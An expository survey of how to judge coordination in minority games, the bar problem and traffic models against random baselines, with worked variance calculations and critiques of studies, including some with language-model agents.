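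When strategies are biased, customers may have to learn in order to get average attendance right. Suppose a bar has 60 seats and 100 potential customers, each with two strategies in which every entry is "go" with probability 1/2. If customers picked a strategy at random, average attendance would be 50. For any given history, about 25 customers have "go" in both strategies and 25 have "stay home" in both, which leaves 50 who can choose. If the same history keeps coming up, 35 of those 50 can learn to go, which fills the bar exactly. Challet and colleagues calculate that this is possible with 80 to 240 customers. In their simulations with a two-week memory, average attendance matched capacity for a range of population sizes around 120, the size at which half the population fills the bar. The range was narrower with longer memories.

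Average attendance is therefore uninformative only if the agents' strategies would already produce it without any learning.

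## What fluctuations above or below the random level prove

De Martino and Marsili take it as a sign of cooperation when attendance fluctuates less than it would with zero-intelligence agents. Whether this follows depends on what causes the fluctuations.

### Individual variances and covariances

The binomial variance assumes independent choices. For any agents at all, the formula also needs a term for each pair of people:

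variance of attendance = sum of the individual variances + sum of the covariances of all pairs, each pair counted twice.

The covariance of two agents is the average product of their deviations. It is positive if they tend to go to the bar on the same nights and negative if one tends to go when the other stays home. In *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, Hart and Johnson explain the minority game in terms of groups whose choices are correlated. Agents who follow the same strategy form a crowd whose choices add up, while agents who follow the opposite strategy form an "anticrowd" whose choices offset the crowd's. A crowd of ten facing an anticrowd of eight produces as much variance as a crowd of two, or as four independent agents.

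If all agents go with the same probability p and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of attendance is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ], as Mori and Johnson derive. The fluctuation ratio is therefore 1 + (N − 1)ρ. With 101 agents, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the variance and a correlation of −0.005 halves it. At −0.01 attendance never changes, and the correlation cannot be lower because variance cannot be negative.

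Any two agents can therefore look almost independent even when the group is perfectly coordinated. An observer watching only two of them would need about 40,000 rounds to tell a correlation of 0.01 from zero. Attendance combines all 5,050 pairs, so the same correlation doubles its variance, which would usually be noticeable within 50 rounds.

A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that anybody chooses independently, because positive and negative correlations can cancel in the sum. Suppose 25 couples each toss a coin every week and either both go to the bar or both stay home. In 25 other households, one of two parents goes out and the other looks after the children. The couples contribute a variance of 25 and the parents contribute none, so the total for these 100 people is 25, the same as for 100 people who each toss their own coin.

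### Independent people with different habits

The individual variances can also lower the ratio. If person i goes with a fixed probability pᵢ, independently of everyone else, the variance of attendance is the sum of all the pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This can be rewritten as

Np̄(1 − p̄) − N·Var(p),

where p̄ is the average probability and Var(p) is the variance of the probabilities across people. The first term is the random baseline for people who all go with probability p̄. The second shows that differences between people always reduce the variance.

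Suppose a bar has 50 seats and 100 potential customers. Half are regulars who go with probability 0.9, and the other half are occasional visitors who go with probability 0.1. Average attendance is 50, and its variance is 100 × 0.09 = 9. The variance would be 25 if everyone decided by tossing a coin. The fluctuation ratio is therefore 9/25 = 0.36, although nobody reacts to anybody else or knows how many people came last week.

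If people choose independently and have fixed habits, their choices can never fluctuate more than a baseline set to their average frequency. A ratio reliably above 1 therefore rules out that explanation, but a ratio below 1 is consistent with it.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they ask whether some species in a community grow when others decline. *Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes their usual measure, which divides the variance of the whole community by the sum of the species' own variances. That sum is the variance the community would have if the species fluctuated independently. The same calculation for the bar gives 9/9 = 1, which correctly shows no covariance. The fluctuation ratio of 0.36 is this 1 multiplied by 9/25, a factor that reflects only people's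 different habits.

Zhao and colleagues separated two similar stabilizing effects in data from North American grasslands. Communities with more plant species tended to be more stable, mainly because independent fluctuations in their species average out. Growth in one species also offset declines in another, which contributed to stability but did not explain why more diverse communities were more stable.

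### When a division of roles counts as coordination

The regulars and occasional visitors waste fewer seats than coin-tossers, so they are coordinated in the broad sense. But this isn't evidence that they achieved anything unless their habits developed in response to the game.

*Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population* (Johnson, Hui and colleagues, 1999) describes a game in which all the agents see the same prediction, which is the option that won the last time the recent history looked the same. Each agent follows the prediction with its own probability p and otherwise does the opposite. An agent gains a point for being in the minority and loses one for being in the majority. When its score falls too low, it changes p at random, by a limited amount, and its score resets to zero. The probabilities were evenly spread at first, but most ended up near 0 or 1, so some agents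 nearly always followed the prediction and others nearly always rejected it. The number of agents choosing a given option then varied less than it would have if the agents had tossed coins.

Learning doesn't always divide agents this way. *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game* reports that in a harsher environment, adaptive agents can do worse as a group than agents that guess at random.

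De Martino and Marsili analyse a simpler game in which agents start with different leanings towards the two options. After each round, all agents shift by the same amount towards the less crowded option, so the differences between their leanings never change. If the shifts are small enough, average attendance settles at half the population. The more the agents differed at the start, the lower the variance is. Learning therefore corrects the average, but the small fluctuations come from the agents' initial differences.

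Chance alone can't be expected to balance the roles. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the 100 customers becomes a regular or an occasional visitor. The variance around each group's average is still 9, but the number of regulars differs from one group to the next, with a variance of 25. Each additional regular raises average attendance by 0.8, so the squared gap between a group's average attendance and the 50 seats averages 0.8² × 25 = 16. Adding the 9 gives an average squared deviation from capacity of 25, the same as for customers who toss a coin before each visit. Randomly assigning roles therefore makes each group's attendance steadier without reducing the average waste.

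The squared deviation from capacity, averaged over many groups, is therefore a better test of whether something has balanced the roles. If it is low from the first round, the agents probably differed from the start, whereas a gradual fall suggests learning.

Neither result shows cooperation in the ordinary sense. *Temporal oscillations and phase transitions in the evolutionary minority game* describes agents who split into opposing groups as cooperating "indirectly", but in Johnson and colleagues' game an agent changes its behaviour only because it has been losing. Evidence of cooperation would have to show agents giving something up, for example by staying home when they expect a free seat. Attendance figures alone can't show this, because they don't record what the agents expected or wanted.

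### Overload without herding

An overcrowded bar is also weak evidence of herding. The mean squared deviation from capacity is the sum of three terms: the squared gap between average attendance and capacity, the variances of individual agents' attendance, and the covariances between agents. Herding raises only the covariances, but agents can also overcrowd the bar by each attending too often, which raises the squared gap.

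In one of Mori and Johnson's experiments, three language-model agents shared a supply of one unit, and their prompts described them all as optimists who expected the bar not to be too crowded. In 89% of rounds, more than one agent requested the unit. Three independent agents who each requested with probability 0.79 would overload the supply just as often. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to "synchronized over-requesting", but the correlations between the agents' requests were close to zero and no larger than chance would typically produce in 100 rounds.

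Such agents would make 2.4 requests per round on average. The squared gap between this average and capacity would be about 1.9, but the variance would be only 0.5. At the capacity-matching baseline, where each agent requests with probability 1/3, the variance is 0.67. The fluctuation ratio would be 0.75, which could be mistaken for coordination even though the system would be overloaded in almost nine rounds out of ten.

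The distinction helps whoever runs the resource choose a remedy. Giving each agent a private source of randomness may help if the agents are herding, but if they request too often, more randomness helps only if it also lowers the average number of requests.

### Signals that everyone can see

Covariances don't prove that agents respond to each other, because something else may be affecting them all. Suppose 100 people each go to the 50-seat bar with probability 0.6 on fine evenings and 0.4 on wet ones, and half of all evenings are fine. Average attendance is 60 in fine weather and 40 in wet weather, and the variance over all evenings is 124, almost five times the random level. This is herding in the sense that people make the same choice more often than independent agents would, even though each person responds only to the weather.

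A shared signal can also make covariances negative. Suppose half the people go with probability 0.9 on fine evenings and 0.1 on wet ones, while the other half do the reverse. Everyone goes half the time, and expected attendance is 50 in any weather. The fluctuation ratio is 0.36, the same as for the regulars and occasional visitors, but here the reduction comes entirely from covariances.

| 100 people, average attendance 50 | Sum of individual variances | Sum of covariances | Variance of attendance | Fluctuation ratio |
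|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a fair coin | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Regulars and occasional visitors | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Everyone prefers fine evenings | 25 | 99 | 124 | 4.96 |
| Half prefer fine evenings, half prefer wet ones | 25 | −16 | 9 | 0.36 |

An observer who knows the signal can calculate the variance separately for fine and wet evenings. Among the people who all prefer fine weather, the variance is 24 on both kinds of evening, which is what independent choices with probability 0.6 or 0.4 would produce, so no excess remains.

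In ecology, the weather can hide competition between species, as well as make them look coordinated when they are not. *Looking for compensation at multiple scales in a wetland bird community* (Barraquand, Picoche and colleagues, 2022) warns against using the variance ratio where one environmental driver affects a whole community. Temperature, for instance, may make the numbers of all the species rise and fall together even if they compete strongly.

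The minority game gives all agents a shared signal, the list of recent winning options. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) considers agents who share a rule that assigns an option to each history. Each agent follows the rule with probability q and otherwise does the opposite. If the rule picks each option equally often, the correlation between two agents is (2q − 1)², whether or not the rule relates to how the other players behave. With q = 0.74, roughly the paper's estimate for one language model, the correlation is about 0.23, and eleven such agents would have a fluctuation ratio of about 3.3. Agents could produce this ratio by trying to outguess the crowd or by sharing an arbitrary habit, such as choosing A after two wins for B.

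### How many rounds a comparison needs

Even zero-intelligence agents rarely produce a ratio of exactly 1 in a finite number of rounds. If attendance is roughly bell-shaped, the standard error of their ratio over T rounds is about √(2/T). The last column of the table gives the range that would contain 95% of their ratios.

| Rounds | Standard error | 95% range for random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.64 to 1.43 |
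| 100 | 0.14 | 0.74 to 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.91 to 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

A ratio of 0.8 after 50 rounds is therefore no evidence of coordination. The same ratio after 1,000 rounds would be strong evidence that something other than chance was reducing the fluctuations.

Chong and colleagues' pilot experiment shows how easily small samples mislead. They had eleven language-model agents play the minority game and analysed 50 rounds from each of one to three runs per condition. When they replaced one of eleven identical agents with a stronger model, the ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.89, which they say fits their theory of herding. But each figure comes from 150 rounds and has a standard error of about 0.12, so the difference could easily be chance. Their lowest ratio, 0.67, is harder to dismiss because it also comes from 150 rounds and is almost three standard errors below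 1. However, it is the lowest of eleven conditions, and the more conditions there are, the more likely one is to be this low by chance.

A sensible test is to simulate the random baseline many times, with the same number of agents, rounds and groups as the experiment, and count how often the simulated ratio is at least as far from 1 as the observed one. If r of n simulated experiments are that extreme, the p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1), the formula Barraquand and colleagues use. If the baseline's probability is estimated from the observed frequency, the analyst should also re-estimate it in each simulated experiment.

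Real agents react to earlier rounds, so their rounds are not independent. A test against zero-intelligence agents is still valid, because those agents' rounds are independent by definition, but the observed ratio is less precise. If attendance has a correlation of 0.5 from one round to the next, and the correlation halves with each further round, 100 rounds measure the ratio only about as precisely as 60 independent ones.

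Running more rounds with one group can't replace running more groups. Hart and Johnson point out that volatility in the minority game differs between runs partly because the agents draw different strategies at the start. Ten thousand rounds with one group show very precisely how that group behaves, but little about how others would.

### Shuffled baselines

A stricter baseline uses the agents' own choices. The analyst shuffles the order of each agent's rounds separately, so every agent still goes as often as before, but any connection between different agents' choices is broken. On average, the variance of the shuffled attendance equals the sum of the individual variances. The regulars and occasional visitors would have a ratio of about 1 against this baseline, so the test correctly finds no covariance. If the same fifty people always go, shuffling changes nothing, so the test gives no information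 about them.

Shuffling also breaks up streaks, such as a person who goes for several weeks in a row and then stays away. Barraquand and colleagues kept such patterns in 35 years of bird counts by moving each species' whole series forwards or backwards by a random number of steps and joining the end to the beginning. This preserves the order within each series but not its alignment with the others. Two series alone allow too few different shifts, so in that case they used a method that randomises a series while keeping the strength of its cycles.

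Neither method can separate a reaction to other agents from a reaction to the weather, because both also break the link between choices and the weather. Shuffling each person's choices separately among fine evenings and among wet ones fixes this. *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014) applies similar reasoning to how people match each other's style in conversation. Any similarity that survives shuffling must come from the shared context, not from turn-by-turn responses. In discussions between Wikipedia editors, the test could not rule out context as the explanation for the remaining similarity.

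Choosing a baseline is harder in the minority game because the agents themselves produce the shared signal, the game's history, and coordinate only through it. Shuffling only among rounds with the same history would preserve each agent's responses to that history, so it could make real coordination look like part of the baseline. This shuffle is suitable for detecting secret communication, for example, but not for testing whether agents have learned to use the history to avoid each other.

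Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, shows that the choice of baseline can reverse a result. Groups of ten language-model agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Some groups received plain instructions, some also received personas, and some received personas and a suggestion to think about what the others might do. In one check, Riedl measured how much better pairs of agents predicted their joint next move than either agent did alone. After a simple correction for trends over time, the first two kinds of group seemed coordinated and the third did not. Riedl then removed what agents would do if each simply followed the feedback on its own, and only the third kind showed coordination (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this stricter baseline more informative, which is reasonable,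 but a conclusion that reverses with the baseline needs support from other measures.

### What the variance leaves out

Variance depends only on how many agents choose each option in each round, so it can't show who gains from coordination. Suppose that in a minority game with 101 players, the same 50 always choose option 1 and the other 51 always choose option 0. This is the best result for the group, but 51 players never win, whereas each would win 46% of the time if everybody tossed coins. The split is also an equilibrium, so none of the 51 can gain by switching alone.

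Johnson and colleagues' smallest example has three agents. If they all toss coins, each loses half a point per round on average. If one always follows the prediction, one always rejects it and the third tosses a coin, the variance falls to a third of the random level and the group's total loss falls from 1.5 points to 1. The first two agents break even. The third is always in the majority, whichever side it picks, and takes the whole loss.

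Variance also doesn't measure whether agents share the losses by taking turns. A bar's attendance is perfectly steady whether the same sixty people go every week or all hundred people rotate through the sixty seats.

In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) propose measuring turn-taking directly and comparing it with its own random baseline. In their game, agents compete to reach a single resource. An agent that arrives alone gets the full reward. If several but not all agents arrive together, each gets a small amount, and if all of them arrive together, nobody gets anything. The researchers calculate one of their scores over every run of n consecutive episodes, where n is the number of agents, by multiplying the share of episodes with a single winner by the share of agents who reached the resource at least once. Perfect rotation scores 1.

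With three agents, random movers scored 0.545 for turn-taking, while agents trained by a standard trial-and-error method scored only 0.200. Part of that low score reflects collisions rather than poor turn-taking, because the score also falls when several agents arrive together. Trained agents in these experiments still often scored above 0.9 on a common fairness measure, the lowest total reward divided by the highest. That measure detects neither problem, because agents who keep colliding can still end up with nearly equal totals.

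## Simulations of adaptive agents in the minority game

Researchers have compared adaptive and zero-intelligence agents most thoroughly in the minority game, where each adaptive agent has a few fixed strategies and follows the one with the most virtual points. The game's two options are symmetric, so average attendance is close to half the population for both kinds of agent, and researchers compare them by how much attendance fluctuates around that average. Adaptive agents can do much better or much worse than agents that toss a coin, depending mainly on how many histories they can react to relative to the number of agents.

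### How the swings depend on memory

Savit and colleagues gave every agent two strategies and varied the memory m and the number of agents, which ranged from 11 to 1,001. Most runs lasted 10,000 rounds, but the largest populations needed 100,000 to give stable results. For 101 agents, they ran 32 games at each memory length, drawing new strategies for each game.

When agents remembered only a few rounds, attendance fluctuated far more than it would if they chose at random, and the size of the fluctuations varied widely between runs. The fluctuations shrank as the memory length, m, grew. They were below the random level at m = 5 and smallest at m = 6, then slowly rose back towards the random level without exceeding it.

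The best memory length depends on the number of agents. Savit and colleagues plotted σ²/N against α, the number of possible histories per agent, and the results for different memory lengths and populations fell on nearly the same curve, with a minimum near α = 0.5. Six rounds of memory allow 64 histories, so 101 agents have α = 0.63. Memory comes in whole rounds, so the next lower value possible for 101 agents is 0.32, with five rounds. About 200 agents would need seven rounds to do as well as 101 agents do with six.

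Adding agents has different effects on the two sides of the minimum. With m = 3, the standard deviation of attendance grew in proportion to N, so ten times as many agents would make it ten times as large. With m = 16, it grew with the square root of N, as it does when agents choose independently, so the same increase would only roughly triple it.

### Why agents with short memories surge together

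Savit and colleagues explain the large swings by following one history, such as 110, through the game. When it first appears, no strategy has earned points on it, so the agents split about as evenly as if they had tossed coins. If option 1 wins, every strategy that prescribes option 1 after 110 gains a point, and agents who have such a strategy will prefer it next time. Each agent drew two strategies at random, so three quarters of them have at least one that prescribes option 1. When 110 appears again, about 76 of the 101 agents choose option 1, and it loses. The strategies that prescribe option 0 then gain a point, which cancels the difference, so the agents split fairly evenly on the third appearance.

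In the simplest case, where an agent's two strategies are otherwise tied, every second appearance of every history would bring a surge of this size, and the fluctuation ratio would be about 13. A strategy's score is the sum of its points from all histories. Longer memories mean more histories, so a single point is less likely to decide which strategy leads, and the surges are smaller.

The agents herd without imitating each other, because they drew their strategies from the same small pool and have seen the same results.

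The surges also remove any pattern that the agents could exploit. In a game with 101 agents and m = 4, Savit and colleagues found that both options were equally likely to win after each of the 16 possible histories. The options were not equally likely to win after histories of five rounds, so an outsider with a longer memory could in principle have predicted the winner better than chance. No agent won significantly more than half the time when m was below 6, but some did when m was 6 or higher. Savit and colleagues call the game with short memories an efficient market because its agents have no profitable information, even though they use the resource very inefficiently.

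### Crowds and anticrowds

Hart and Johnson calculate the size of the swings from the number of agents who follow each strategy. They use a reduced set of strategies (8 of the 16 possible for m = 2), in which any two either always disagree or agree on exactly half of the histories. Two strategies that agree on half of the histories produce uncorrelated choices if all histories are equally common, so only pairs of opposite strategies affect the variance. Simulations with the reduced set give practically the same volatility as those with all strategies.

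At any moment, the eight strategies can be ranked by score. Every agent that holds the best strategy uses it, but an agent uses the worst only if it drew that strategy twice. If 101 agents are spread evenly over all possible pairs of strategies, the expected number using each strategy is as follows.

| Pair of opposite strategies | Crowd | Anticrowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 23.7 | 1.6 | 22.1 |
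| Second best and second worst | 20.5 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Third best and third worst | 17.4 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Fourth best and fourth worst | 14.2 | 11.0 | 3.2 |

Each pair adds a quarter of its squared difference to the variance of attendance. The total is 209, or 8.3 times the random level. For other short memories, the same calculation gives a fluctuation ratio of about 1/(3α), so halving the number of histories doubles the variance. This agrees with the slope Savit and colleagues found at small α.

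As memory grows, so does the number of strategies, so fewer agents have one of the best and more have two poor ones. The agents with two poor strategies form the anticrowds. At m = 6, the reduced set has 128 strategies and the 101 agents hold 202 between them, so a crowd often faces an anticrowd of similar size. At m = 10, there are 2,048 strategies, and hardly any two agents use the same strategy or opposite ones. The agents therefore act almost independently, which brings the variance back to the random level.

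The estimate 1/(3α) keeps falling as memory grows, so it cannot hold for long memories. It assumes that the agents cover all pairs of strategies evenly, but 101 agents cannot cover 128 × 128 pairs.

The theory also explains why giving agents more strategies can make the group worse off. Agents with many strategies rarely have only poor ones, so the anticrowds shrink. In simulations by Cavagna, the dip below the random level was shallower when each agent had more strategies. The curve therefore depends on both α and the number of strategies per agent.

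### The exact solution

Physicists later solved the game for very large populations, using methods developed for disordered materials. Their solution divides the variance into three parts. For agents with two strategies, it gives

fluctuation ratio = (1 + Q)/[2(1 + χ)²] + (1 − Q)/2 + Σ.

Q measures how consistently agents stick to one strategy. It is 0 if every agent uses both strategies equally often and 1 if nobody ever switches. χ measures how strongly their behaviour responds to a small disturbance. The first term is the predictability H, divided by the variance that agents tossing coins would produce. The second term is the randomness left by individual agents who keep switching. Σ stands for collective fluctuations, such as the surges described above.

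At large α, Q, χ and Σ all approach zero, so the ratio approaches ½ + ½ = 1, the random level. Challet and colleagues give a version of the formula for a bar that seats a fraction ℓ of the population, with √(ℓ(1 − ℓ))/2 as the common factor. With ℓ = 1/2, their formula gives twice the variance of agents who choose by coin toss at large α. Replacing the factor with ℓ(1 − ℓ)/2 gives the random level, so the square root is probably a misprint.

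Σ is practically zero when α is above 0.3374, and the other two terms can be calculated.

| α | Predictability | Individual randomness | Fluctuation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.337 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Very large | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At their best, these agents therefore have about a ninth of the variance of coin-tossers. Each agent looks for patterns in which option wins, and this lowers the variance by removing predictability. Moro explains in *The Minority Game: an introductory guide* that the agents' learning minimises predictability rather than their collective losses.

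Predictability reaches zero at α = 0.3374. Heimel and Coolen show in *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game* that this happens when the share of agents who still switch strategies equals α. With 1,000 agents, there would be about 337 histories and 337 switchers, and the other 663 agents would have settled permanently on one strategy. Predictability is zero only if average attendance equals half the population after each of the 337 histories. Each switcher contributes one adjustable quantity, how often it uses each strategy, so 337 switchers would plausibly be just enough to meet these 337 conditions.

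Heimel and Coolen studied a version of the game in which agents compare their strategies only after many rounds. They used a different method from the original solution but found the same transition point. Above that point, the share of settled agents in their simulations with 4,000 agents closely matched the calculated share.

At large α, the ratio is 1 even though the agents are not tossing coins. After any given history, about half of them have two strategies that prescribe the same option, so they have no choice to make. Because strategies are assigned at random, this half leans towards one option by a fixed amount, which accounts for half of the variance. The other half of the variance comes from agents whose strategies disagree and who switch between them. Moro writes that predictability vanishes again at large α because the agents behave almost randomly, but this conflicts with the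 exact formula.

Nobody could use this predictability in practice, because with m = 16 there are 65,536 possible histories, and most of them would never appear in a game of 10,000 rounds.

### Random histories work as well as real ones

Cavagna showed that the agents can coordinate without seeing the real history of the game. In each round, Cavagna's program showed all the agents the same random history. They looked it up in their strategies as usual, and their strategies still earned points for predicting the real winner. With 101 agents, volatility followed the same curve as in the original game, including the minimum below the random level.

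But when each agent received a different invented history, all coordination disappeared. The variance matched that of agents choosing at random, for any memory length and any number of strategies per agent.

A history therefore acts as a shared signal, like the weather in the earlier bar example. The agents learn to offset each other's choices after each value of the signal, even if it contains no information about the game. Cavagna concludes that agents in the model cannot forecast from an understanding of the past, so low volatility in this game is not evidence that they have found real patterns in earlier rounds.

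Real histories do matter for some other results. Moro points out that attendance cycles regularly when memories are short, and these cycles disappear if the histories are random. In the bar problem, Challet and colleagues found that real and random histories can lead to different average attendance and fluctuations, because a few real histories keep coming up if the bar is usually below or above capacity.

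### The same population can end up above or below random

Below the transition, the outcome also depends on the strategies' initial scores, which simulations usually set to zero. Moro reports simulations in which one of each agent's two strategies started with 100 points instead. The region of high volatility disappeared, and attendance fluctuated very little at values of α where, with initial scores of zero, it fluctuates more than it would if agents tossed coins.

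Surges occur only when many agents have strategies with nearly tied scores, so that the points from a single round can make them switch strategies together. Agents with one strategy clearly ahead don't switch immediately. If that strategy keeps losing, its lead shrinks, and these agents can switch at different times.

Heimel and Coolen calculated both outcomes for small α. If agents start with little or no preference, the fluctuation ratio is at most about 1/(πα), very close to the 1/(3α) from the theory of crowds. If they start with a strong enough preference, the ratio is proportional to α. Adding agents without changing the number of histories therefore increases the ratio in the first case and reduces it in the second, though the strategies and the rules for choosing between them are the same.

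Heimel and Coolen calculated that the boundary lies where half the difference between an agent's two starting scores is 0.242, in the units of their model. Simulations with 4,000 agents were consistent with this but not conclusive, because values of α below about 0.0125 would have required too much computing power.

In the low-volatility state, almost all agents stick to one strategy, but their initial preferences alone were not enough to coordinate them. If nobody ever switched, each agent would follow one randomly drawn strategy, and attendance would vary across histories as much as it does when agents toss coins. The agents who did switch must therefore have reduced the variance.

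A fluctuation ratio above 1 at small α is therefore partly a result of how most researchers start the game, and doesn't show that agents who adapt this way must do worse than random ones.

### Learning speed and noise

Agents in the standard game always follow the leading strategy, even if it is only a point ahead. In *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets*, Marsili and Challet examine agents that react more gradually. Their simplest model has no public information, so agents only learn how often to choose each option. Each agent keeps a score that rises when option 1 would have been the better choice and falls when option 0 would have been. The higher the score, the more likely the agent is to choose option 1.

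The learning rate Γ determines how strongly the score affects the choice. If y is the score multiplied by Γ, the agent chooses option 1 with probability (1 + tanh y)/2, where tanh is an S-shaped function that is close to y for small values and levels off at −1 and +1. In a large population whose agents all start without a preference, y changes from one round to the next according to

y(next) = y − Γ tanh y.

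A small y therefore becomes roughly (1 − Γ)y. With Γ = 1.8, each round multiplies y by −0.8, so the agents overshoot by less each time and end up choosing each option with probability 1/2. With Γ = 2.5, each round multiplies y by −1.5, and the overshoot grows until tanh levels off. With 101 agents, attendance at option 1 would then alternate between about 86 and 15, giving a fluctuation ratio of about 50. Average attendance is half the population in both cases.

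The threshold learning rate in this model is Γ = 2. In the full minority game, Marsili and Challet calculate that it rises from 4 at very small α to about 7 at the transition. Above the transition, agents can react at any speed without causing such surges. The standard game corresponds to an infinite learning rate, which is another reason for its large swings at small α.

Randomness in individual choices can similarly reduce collective fluctuations. In *Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game with Inhomogeneous Decision Noise*, Coolen, Heimel and Sherrington found that it generally damps collective oscillations, which explains why it reduces volatility under some conditions. In *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*, Marsili and Challet compare this randomness to a temperature. They found that it acts like the inverse of a temperature for the population as a whole,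 so more random individual choices can make the group less volatile.

Agents also need to keep long records. Moro simulated 100 agents in a simplified version of the game where strategies were scored only on recent rounds. When the record was short, the agents never did better than coin-tossers. They did better only when they kept scores over many more rounds than there were histories.

### Agents who allow for their own effect

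Agents in the standard game ignore their own effect on the result. Marsili and Challet let agents correct for this by subtracting some or all of their own choice from the sum of all choices before updating their scores. If 101 agents split 51 to 50, an agent in the majority that subtracts its whole choice sees the other 100 split evenly and has no reason to change.

In the model without public information, slow learners who ignore their own effect minimise ⟨A⟩², where ⟨A⟩ is the average difference between the two sides. They stop adjusting once the average is zero, even if each of them is still tossing a coin. If agents correct for a fraction η of their own effect, they instead minimise

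⟨A⟩² − η × (sum of all mᵢ²),

where mᵢ is agent i's average choice in the −1/+1 coding, not its memory. The new term is largest when every mᵢ is −1 or +1, so agents end up always choosing the same option, with the two sides as equal as possible. With 101 agents who start without a preference, this would reduce the fluctuation ratio from 1 to about 0.01.

In the full game, Marsili and Challet simulated 101 agents with eight possible histories, which put α at 0.08, well below the transition. When agents who always followed their leading strategy allowed for their own effect on the outcome, the variance fell by a factor of more than 100. Below the transition, even a small correction makes the variance drop suddenly, whereas above it the improvement is gradual. Each agent's payoff also rises as it corrects more fully, so selfish agents would have a reason to do so.

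Such agents come much closer to perfect coordination than those in the standard game by pursuing their own interests more accurately. With the full correction, they reach a Nash equilibrium, which agents in the standard game generally do not.

But equilibrium alone doesn't guarantee low volatility. Marsili and Challet describe a family of equilibria in which some pairs of agents always take opposite sides and everybody else tosses a coin. With 100 agents and 30 such pairs, only 40 agents contribute to the variance, so the ratio is 0.4. The ratio is 0 with 50 pairs and 1 with none, which is the random baseline and the most wasteful equilibrium in this family.

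### When adaptive customers do worse at the bar

Similar surges occur in the bar problem. In their simulations of a 60-seat bar, Challet and colleagues also counted one dissatisfied person for each empty seat and each excess customer.

When customers remembered only whether the bar was overcrowded on each of the last two nights, average attendance matched capacity for populations around 120, but more people were dissatisfied than when customers ignored the past and decided at random whether to go. If 120 customers each toss a coin, attendance differs from 60 by about 4.4 people on average, or 3.6% of the population. With four possible histories and 120 customers, the ratio of histories to customers, α, is about 0.03. This is far below the transition, so large swings in attendance are expected.

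Attendance fluctuated most when the strategies would have filled the bar exactly, and somewhat smaller or larger populations wasted less. This peak shrank as memory grew and disappeared with a six-night memory, for which α is 0.53 at a population of 120.

### Rules that come close to an even split

Agents can do far better with a simple rule if they know how many chose each option, not just which option won. *Emergent Cooperation amongst Competing Agents in Minority Games* (Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti, 2011) proposes a rule in which agents on the smaller side stay and those on the larger side switch with some probability. This probability is set so that, on average, just enough agents move to even out the two sides.

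Suppose 101 agents split 55 to 46. Four of the 55 should move, so each switches with probability 4/55. The number who move has a standard deviation of 1.9, so the next split will usually be within about two agents of the best one. Each repetition of this step reduces a large imbalance to roughly its square root, so 10,001 agents who start 50 away from an even split would typically be about 7 away after one round and 3 after two.

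Once the split is 51 to 50, nobody moves and the same 51 agents lose in every round. They can win only if some agents switch again, which makes the swings slightly larger. Dhar and colleagues show that a rule with this extra switching can still keep the average deviation from the best possible result to the order of N^ε for any ε above zero, compared with the square root of N for agents that toss coins. They also show that no agent can expect to gain by abandoning the rule on its own.

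In *Continuous transition of social efficiencies in the stochastic strategy minority game*, Biswas, Ghosh and colleagues (2012) found that agents can reach the best split without knowing the imbalance exactly, as long as their guesses are good enough. If they guess twice the true imbalance, twice as many move as necessary, and the two sides swap sizes. The same overshoot occurs when agents learn too fast.

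Biswas and colleagues also added agents who always choose at random. Adding just one stops the same people from losing forever. If the other 100 agents have divided 50 to 50, the random agent always loses because its side has 51 members. The split is as even as possible in every round, and each of the other 100 wins half the time. Biswas and colleagues found that with two random agents, everybody could gain equally while fluctuations remained very small.

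More recent simulations use Q-learning, in which agents estimate the long-run value of each option in each situation. They usually choose the option with the higher estimate but sometimes explore by choosing at random. In *Optimal coordination in Minority Game* (2023), Zheng, Cai and colleagues report that such agents reached the best possible split if they valued both past experience and future rewards and explored moderately. About half came to prefer one option and the rest the other. When the balance between exploring and using what they had learned was wrong, they coordinated only partly or did worse than coin-tossers.

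Random exploration alone can't make a group perform worse than coin-tossers. If half of the agents prefer each option and every agent explores independently in a fraction ε of rounds, the fluctuation ratio is ε(2 − ε). This is about 0.04 when ε is 0.02, and it reaches 1 only when agents explore in every round. A ratio above 1 requires agents to make the same choices at the same time, for example because they have learned similar responses to the same recent results.

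## Simulations of traffic, restaurants and other shared resources

Drivers in a city share hundreds of streets, but each driver can use only some of them. The random baseline therefore depends on how many streets there are and which ones each driver can choose.

### A random baseline for many resources

Unlike a bar, which has one attendance figure per night, a city with 200 streets has 200 traffic figures per day. De Martino and Marsili describe such systems by how evenly the average load, or number of users, is spread over the resources and by how much each resource's load fluctuates around its own average. They measure unevenness as the average squared difference between a resource's average load and the average for all resources. They call this H, the letter they also use for predictability in the minority game, because uneven loads are predictable, so anyone who knows which streets are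 usually quiet can take them.

Suppose 600 people each pick one of 200 car parks at random every day. By the binomial formula, the load on each car park has an average of 3 and a variance of 600 × (1/200) × (199/200), or just under 3. With many resources, the variance under random choice is nearly equal to the average load. All the car parks have the same average, so unevenness is zero. This holds only if everybody can choose any car park, but drivers usually have only a few sensible routes.

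### Drivers with two routes each

In *Adaptive drivers in a model of urban traffic*, De Martino, Marsili and Mulet simulate a city with a square grid of 200 streets. Each driver travels daily between the same two points and has two fixed routes, randomly generated and each 50 streets long. A traffic bulletin gives the load on every street. Drivers keep a score for each route and lower it every day in proportion to the traffic along that route. Optimizers take the route with the higher score, while random drivers choose either route with equal probability.

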